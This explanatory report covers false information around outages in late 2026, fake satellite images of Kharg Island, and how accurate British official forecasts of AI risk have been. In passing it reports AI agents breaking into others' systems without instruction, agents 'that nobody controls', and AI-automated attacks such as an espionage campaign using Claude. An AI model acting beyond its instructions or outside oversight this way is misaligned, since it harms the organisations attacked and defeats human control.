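There is no public case of a blackout caused by this kind of deception. The best-known attack using false readings, Stuxnet, hid damage at a nuclear plant and did not target a power grid. Accidental data errors have caused more trouble. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the regional coordinator overseeing FirstEnergy's grid could not get reliable results from its state estimator because the program lacked current information about a line that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on.

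### The American outages of November 2026

Real failures can also lead to false information. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* lists 13 services with reported faults in the week from 11 November 2026. Nine of the organisations confirmed a fault, and none blamed hackers. The other four reports came from customers' complaints to a tracking site, and two of the banks involved said their systems were working normally. There were therefore fewer outages than the list suggests. The table gives the main confirmed outages.

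| Organisation | What went wrong | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from 12 November | Outlook and other services failed | Several factors, including a software bug from July |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Airports halted departures nationwide | Faulty installation of a router |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Some transactions were slow | Software bug |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Departures were late | Equipment fault |
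| Apple, 17 November | Some services failed | Internal update |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | A classified internal network went down | Routine maintenance |

The aviation failure did by far the most damage. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that it began during work on a communications link at El Dorado, Arkansas. Data flooded the network, and older equipment became unstable as it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The failure degraded radio and radar links at 17 of the 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic. Controllers still had some radio and radar, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

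FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, summarised in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). A technician had gone ahead with an installation without knowing about a defect in the main fibre-optic line, and the installation sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line. "We had a bad installation," Bedford said. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, not all because of the failure.

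#### What officials said

Officials ruled out an attack early. During the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was "no indication" of a threat, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told CNBC, "This is not a cyber attack." Al-Aqidi's *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* recounts a congressional hearing on 18 November at which the FBI's deputy director and other witnesses testified that nothing they had found linked the outages to one another or pointed to a coordinated attack.

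Mullin was less careful about AI. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports that he told Fox News he was 98% certain hackers were not involved. He did not explain the figure. He then repeated an unnamed contact's theory that software able to write and repair code had overwhelmed older systems, but did not identify any such software. Microsoft denied that AI agents had caused its outage, and the company behind a new AI tool for air traffic control denied any part in the ground stop.

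AI may have contributed in a more ordinary way. Clayton said that organisations were patching and upgrading many systems at once. Senator Mark Warner, in The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust*, attributed the outages to the pressure to fix the many flaws that AI is finding. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* makes the same claim about the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), and argues that the patches may have prevented something worse. The connection is plausible, because a hurried patch can introduce a bug, but it is unproven, because Chase mentioned only a software bug and the NSA only maintenance. This explanation doesn't apply to the FAA, which was replacing an old copper line.

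#### The rumours

Claims of an imminent nationwide blackout in the United States began in late October, before any of the outages. The outages seemed to confirm them, as did a national test of the emergency alert system, which the government had announced in September and scheduled for 17 November. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) describes TikTok videos that predicted a 90-day blackout starting that day. One used altered footage in which President Trump appeared to announce the blackout, and the account that shared it also promoted cryptocurrency. When nothing happened, new posts moved the date to 3 December, which was only the backup date for the alert test.

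*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that suspected bots of unknown origin produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts about the outages. People presumably wrote most of the rest. Nobody has shown that a foreign government was responsible, and the cryptocurrency advertising suggests that some of the people behind the rumours wanted money.

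Together, the rumours and the outages led shoppers to stock up on water, batteries and long-lasting food at Costco, and most of its expensive generators had sold out online by 15 November. In a poll of 1,050 likely voters reported in Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% called them a coincidence and 26% were unsure.

That 46% is a poor measure of gullibility, because real hackers were active in the same weeks. Stolen data on JPMorgan's customers leaked while the bank was explaining an unrelated fault. Someone who suspected an attack also did not necessarily believe the country would lose power for 90 days. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, told Watford that viral posts are not evidence of a wider change in belief and that most such theories soon fade.

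People also suspected hackers of causing blackouts long before anyone could blame AI. After power failed in San Francisco and New York on the same morning in April 2017, and in Los Angeles the day before, a conspiracy website suggested a cyberattack on the grid. Snopes' *Were Power Outages in Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York Caused* (2017) traced the failures to an overloaded circuit breaker, a failed service line and a construction accident. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal prompted similar speculation before authorities ruled out an attack.

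A Facebook post falsely warned that a fault in Britain's National Grid would black out large parts of the country from 4 p.m. on 19 November. The Journal's *Debunked* (2026) reports that the company denied the rumour three days in advance, and no blackout occurred. The government had launched a campaign in October asking households to keep three days' supplies, and the BBC had published an article about plans for a national power cut. Both were sensible, but they may have made the rumour more believable.

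### Pictures of Kharg Island

Kharg Island handled about 90% of Iran's oil exports before the war, so a convincing fake image of its destruction could influence oil traders as well as generals. Fake satellite images of fires there appeared after Google released a short-lived tool in July 2026. Such images are more credible than phone videos because few people can take their own satellite pictures to compare.

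The US president then posted fakes himself. On 26 July, Trump published AI images of a huge attack on Kharg Island (Ben Ari, 2026, *Trump releases AI images of attack on Kharg*). At the end of August, a few hours after American forces had struck a different Iranian island, he posted an AI video with the words "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" Irish Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (2026) noted several hours later that there was no evidence of an attack on Kharg. Some analysts took the video as a threat to Iran (The Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump Posts AI-Generated Video Showing Kharg Island*).

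If a president said his forces had destroyed an oil terminal, traders would normally treat the statement as close to proof. When a president posts about strikes that never happened, traders have a harder time knowing which of his later statements to believe. Nobody appears to have linked any of the Kharg pictures to a lasting change in oil prices or to a military decision.

Experts can still catch many such fakes. In March an Iranian newspaper published a satellite image that it said showed a wrecked American radar in Qatar, and the image received millions of views. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that researchers matched it to an older picture of a base in Bahrain, partly because a row of cars was in the same places. Commercial satellite companies can also photograph a site again, as one did to show that pictures of a burning airport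 terminal in Niger were false. But markets can react before a new photograph is ready.

### How often falsehoods have caused serious harm

Serious harm from any of these causes is rare. The Lancaster picture delayed 32 trains, while one badly installed router in Arkansas contributed to the cancellation of thousands of flights. The London blackout was only simulated, and no grid is publicly known to have failed because of consistent false readings. Banks have suffered most, but the rumours that hurt them most were about real losses.

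The count of incidents may be too low for false readings, because a utility that never discovers the deception will record an equipment fault. A large undercount is less likely for public hoaxes, which need an audience to work. Small stoppages will probably become more common, because a fake picture of a broken bridge now costs almost nothing to make and a careful operator has to respond to it.

A falsehood would do the most damage during a real emergency. The Lancaster picture was believable because the ground had just shaken, and the American blackout rumour was more convincing because people could see outages for themselves. An attacker who had cut off part of a city's water could also issue a fake official notice saying the rest was poisoned, and residents without power or a phone signal would struggle to check it. Utilities can prepare by agreeing with local radio stations how to confirm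 a genuine warning. Households that already have three days' food and water have less reason to rush to the shops when a rumour spreads.

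## How accurate earlier official warnings have been

In October 2023 the British government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, which made predictions about AI with specific dates. It drew on intelligence assessments, research and outside experts, and used official likelihood terms for some of its statements. Its most precise predictions held up well. The prediction that political risks would become as serious as digital ones seems to have been wrong, and several other statements were too vague to be proved wrong.

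### The 2023 assessment, statement by statement

The paper gives its deadline inconsistently, as "by 2025", "to 2025" and, in one place, "over the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. The fairest deadline is the end of 2025 for all its predictions except those about synthetic media, which it dated to 2026.

| Statement | Probability given | Precise enough to be wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
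| AI is more likely to amplify old risks than create new ones | None | Partly | Right so far |
| Digital risks will be the most likely and have the highest impact | None | Barely | Probably right, but AI's share of the harm is unknown |
| Political risks will become as significant as digital ones | None | Barely | No sign of it |
| Physical risks will rise as AI enters infrastructure | 55% to 75% | No | Impossible to score |
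| AI will fully automate hacking | 25% to 35% | Only if "fully" has a definition | Did not happen in known attacks |
| Open models will surpass the leading commercial ones | 10% to 20% | Yes | Did not happen |
| Synthetic media could be a large proportion of online content | None | No | Impossible to score |

#### Old risks and new ones

The first prediction has remained accurate past its deadline. The NCSC reported in its latest annual review that none of the AI use it had seen in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a genuine account. Even an AI agent designed to take up to 100,000 malicious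 actions without human approval used no new techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

A possible exception is "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's cloud account to use its AI models at its expense. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases that cost victims more than $100,000 in a day. This crime was impossible before AI models existed, but the thieves often get in with leaked passwords, which is an old method. The phrase "wholly new" lets someone defending the warning classify almost anything as old.

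#### Digital, political and physical risks

Cyberattacks did a lot of damage in Britain during the period. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the NCSC classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant. Jarnecki (2025), commenting for RUSI, noted that the more serious "highly significant" incidents had risen by 50% in a year. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused long and severe disruption. But nobody has publicly shown that AI was important to that attack, so it is better evidence for a prediction about cyberattacks than for one about AI.

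Political harm on a similar scale did not occur. Researchers found no evidence that AI fakes changed the result of the British, French or European elections of 2024. Because the warning never defined "significant", a defender of it could still cite a slow loss of public trust, which is much harder to measure than a factory shutdown.

The NCSC did better with a narrower claim. In its 2023 annual review, as ITPro reported at the time, it predicted that hostile groups would "almost certainly" use language models to write election disinformation. They did, and a Russian operation had already started using an OpenAI model to rewrite political news that September. The NCSC predicted only that groups would try this, which is much easier to get right than predicting what effect it would have.

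The prediction about physical risks used the official term "likely", but no one can directly observe a rise in risk. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that in November 2026 the NCSC judged that AI inside infrastructure had given attackers more ways in. That judgment is consistent with the prediction, but so is the lack of any known case in which generative AI installed by a utility caused physical damage.

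#### Automated hacking

The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude was the closest hacking had come to full automation by the end of 2025. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) reports that people still approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and which data to take.

In a 2025 laboratory experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, however, language models had already planned and carried out attacks on realistic company networks with no human intervention, according to IDM's *AI Systems Can Execute Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The lead researcher, Brian Singer, stressed that the scenarios were constrained. The British warning did not specify whether a laboratory demonstration would count. Because it was about threats, it is reasonable to require a real attack, and by that standard the less likely outcome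 did not happen.

#### Open models and synthetic media

The prediction about open models was the clearest of the seven. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger model. Downloadable models have since stayed some months behind the best closed models.

The prediction about synthetic media was less clear. "Could" is not a term on the yardstick, and "online content" might have meant items published, items viewed or something else. The difference matters because Graphite, a search marketing company, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of the new articles in a sample of English-language web pages, but also found that articles by people still dominated Google's search results. The prediction also seems to have been mainly about fake video and audio,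 which Graphite did not count. In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, had repeated a bolder estimate that is easier to test, that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026.

#### A numerical score

Weather forecasters grade predictions with the Brier score. They take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

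Three statements in the 2023 assessment have both a yardstick term and a reasonably clear outcome. Using the middle of each band, the assessment gave a 30% chance to automated hacking and a 15% chance to open models surpassing commercial ones. Neither happened, so these score 0.09 and about 0.02. It also rated it almost certain (about 97.5%) that developers would release larger and better language models. They did, so this scores close to zero. The three scores average about 0.04.

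That is a very good score, but the third prediction was easy. The average also depends heavily on the definition of fully automated hacking. If the Carnegie Mellon experiment counts, the hacking prediction scores 0.49 instead of 0.09, and the average rises to 0.17.

### The NCSC's forecasts

In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Unusually, the NCSC also said that more frequent, more complex and more damaging attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively.

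British evidence on the accuracy of earlier warnings is mixed. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports the government's 2025/26 survey, in which 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack, about the same as the previous year, when the figure fell. The survey's figure for ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. The NCSC had expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, but impersonation fell from 17% in 2023 to 12%. However, the most serious incidents became more common in 2025, as Jarnecki noted.

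The survey counts businesses that noticed an attack, so it counts a business attacked 50 times only once and may miss one fooled by a perfect fake. The NCSC's proposed test is also flawed because attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI, and better defences could keep the total steady even if AI makes attackers more capable. A fair test would have to compare attacks that used AI with those that did not.

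The NCSC's incident counts are of little use for judging the trend. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports 80 nationally significant incidents for the year to August 2026, down from 204. But in April the agency's chief executive said it was handling four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the total would have passed 80 by late January. A change in how the agency classifies incidents could explain the gap, but until the agency explains the figures, the drop is not reliable evidence of improvement.

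The NCSC underestimated how much AI would help attackers move through a network after breaking in. It expected "minimal uplift" for skilled attackers and none for novices. By September 2025, within the two years its forecast covered, the Chinese espionage group was using Claude to do this work.

#### Forecasts to 2027 and 2028

In May 2025 the NCSC published a second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It predicted that AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws, and shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. That prediction looks right. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes an August 2026 campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in print server software. The campaign began four days after the flaws became public, and the attacker probably used AI to write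 the attack code and list the targets.

The NCSC also judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and said skilled people would need to stay involved. A discovery Google reported in November 2026 makes that judgement less secure. Google found a criminal's server with a program called exploit_agent, which compares software before and after a security update, identifies what the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack without human involvement. Google had never before seen attackers fully automate those stages. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished this from full autonomy across every stage of an intrusion. On the public evidence, the forecast therefore still holds, though it has up to a year left to run if "to 2027" includes 2027 itself.

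Two newer forecasts run to 2028. The first, from June 2026, is that attackers will use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure equipment. RUSI's summary described this as "likely", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) quotes the agency's term as "highly likely", which raises the probability from 55–75% to 80–90%. The second, from November, is that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* gives this as "highly likely", while techUK gives it as "likely". The scale's seven defined terms are of limited use if people omit "highly" when they repeat a forecast.

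### The case that security bodies exaggerate

Security bodies have reasons to overstate threats, since warnings help to justify budgets. In autumn 2026, around the time of the NCSC's review, the British government announced more than £300 million for AI security and cyber defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, this included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with AI agents that nobody controls. The timing is weak evidence of overstatement, because a government that sincerely believed the threat was growing would also spend money on it.

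Blame is a stronger incentive. An official who expects 19 times as much blame for missing an attack as for raising a false alarm will want to warn whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. Of the warnings issued at that threshold, 19 out of 20 will be false. The public may still want them if an attack would cost 19 times as much as the precautions. The official exaggerates only by describing a 5% chance as "likely".

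Secrecy makes exaggeration hard to detect. Tech Monitor reported that ministers described the NCSC's 2025 forecast as a declassified intelligence assessment when they released it. Readers could see the judgements but not all the evidence behind them.

The errors in the written forecasts don't mostly overstate the danger, as we would expect if these pressures had distorted them. The 2023 assessment overstated political risks, but it correctly gave fully automated hacking less than an even chance at a time of great public alarm about AI. The NCSC underestimated how much AI would help intruders.

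Speeches and press notices fit the theory better. The NCSC announced its January 2024 forecast under the headline "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI", but in the forecast itself it called AI only "likely" to contribute to the ransomware threat. In a December 2024 press notice, the agency said criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, as if its forecast had already come true. In November 2026 its chief executive spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Nobody will be able to check whether he was right, because "real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick.

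### The case that they warn too little

Other pressures discourage public warnings. Officials have to clear secret material before they publish it, and AI can change considerably in the meantime. When Britain's National Risk Register first mentioned AI in August 2023, the Labour MP Darren Jones complained that AI was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor (2023). The government published a much fuller assessment less than three months later, so the delay was short in that case.

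Politics may matter more. Critics at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, accused the US intelligence agencies of understating cyber risks in their 2026 threat assessment. Emilio Iasiello, a former government cyber analyst, defended the agencies in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, arguing that a public summary should rank threats without raising the alarm and that the organisations at risk receive the details privately. But he warned that an assessment that matches government policy too closely can look politicised. The agencies' silence on AI-made disinformation raises that suspicion, although nobody has shown that politicians ordered it.

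Dependence on companies is the best-documented cause of late warnings. The 2023 paper judged it "highly likely" that governments would lack full insight into private AI development. Australia's government later learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, nearly three months after it happened. The paper did not list AI agents breaking into other people's systems without instruction among the most significant risks. It said only that unanticipated risks would almost certainly emerge, some of them because AI is unpredictable, which was correct but not specific enough to prepare for.

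On the whole, British officials overestimated AI as a political weapon and underestimated its ability to break into computer systems. This may be because in 2023 they could see AI write fluent propaganda but had not yet seen it work through a long task by itself. That is more likely than a general tendency to exaggerate or understate threats, which would have produced errors in the same direction. The sample is small, though, and comes from only one country.

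### When people act on a warning

A good warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose 1,000 waterworks share a flaw, and an agency warns that attackers will break into 100 of them. After the warning, 900 waterworks fix the flaw, and attackers break into 10 of the remaining 100. The warning then looks exaggerated tenfold, although the same rate of attack would have produced 100 break-ins if no waterworks had fixed the flaw.

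The critic should look at the waterworks that ignored the warning. Attackers broke into 10% of them, the rate the agency predicted for all 1,000. Real comparisons are harder to interpret, because a utility that ignores warnings probably neglects other precautions too, but they are much better than counting attacks alone. The NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 alerts about flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. It could compare break-ins among recipients that updated promptly with those among similar recipients that did not.

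Agencies and companies can also abuse this defence by claiming that any false alarm averted a disaster. Google said that its early discovery of one attacker's tool "may have prevented" a wide-scale attack. That is plausible because the attacker had planned such an attack, but nobody can know how many victims it would have had.

Recent elections suggest that the 2023 assessment overstated the danger of AI fakes, and that preparation by officials and platforms was not the only reason the fakes did little harm in 2024. The United States then closed or cut much of its federal work against foreign influence, yet foreign campaigns still appear to have had minimal effect on the 2026 midterms. This is only a rough test, because states, companies and researchers kept up some defences.

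The NCSC handled this problem better in its 2025 forecast by making the prediction conditional. It saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change" in security measures. If owners improve their defences and nothing happens, the forecast has not failed. However, the condition is useful only if someone measures whether defences improved.

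### What a checkable warning would contain

A few changes would make the November 2026 ransomware forecast checkable. "AI-powered malware" needs a definition, because criminals already use AI to write ordinary malware. "By 2028" could mean the first day of that year or the last. Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened, which is difficult because victims often cannot tell how attackers made their tools.

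| What to state | Example for the ransomware forecast |
|---|---|
| The event | Malware that consults an AI model during the attack locks computers at a British infrastructure operator |
| The threshold | An essential service stops for at least 24 hours |
| The deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| The probability | 85% |
| The judge and the evidence | An independent panel that can see confidential incident reports |
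| The assumption about defences | Operators replace old equipment no faster than in 2026 |

The example is stricter than the NCSC's forecast, which could come true without a service stopping, so an agency might give the example a lower probability. Choosing a threshold would make officials decide how much harm they expect.

Including a date and a percentage in a forecast gives away very little, though some officials will object that precise forecasts reveal secrets or tell attackers what to try. That concern is a good reason to withhold the name of a vulnerable power station. An agency can also keep sensitive forecasts secret and publish only its overall accuracy score. In 2014 the researchers David Mandel and Alan Barnes graded more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which was possible because the analysts had given numerical probabilities. They found the forecasts accurate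 on the whole and, if anything, too cautious.

The public could learn little about the NCSC's judgement from a single result, because an event with an 85% chance fails to happen about one time in seven. If the agency published 20 such forecasts, about 17 should come true, and if only 10 did, the public would have good evidence that it exaggerates.
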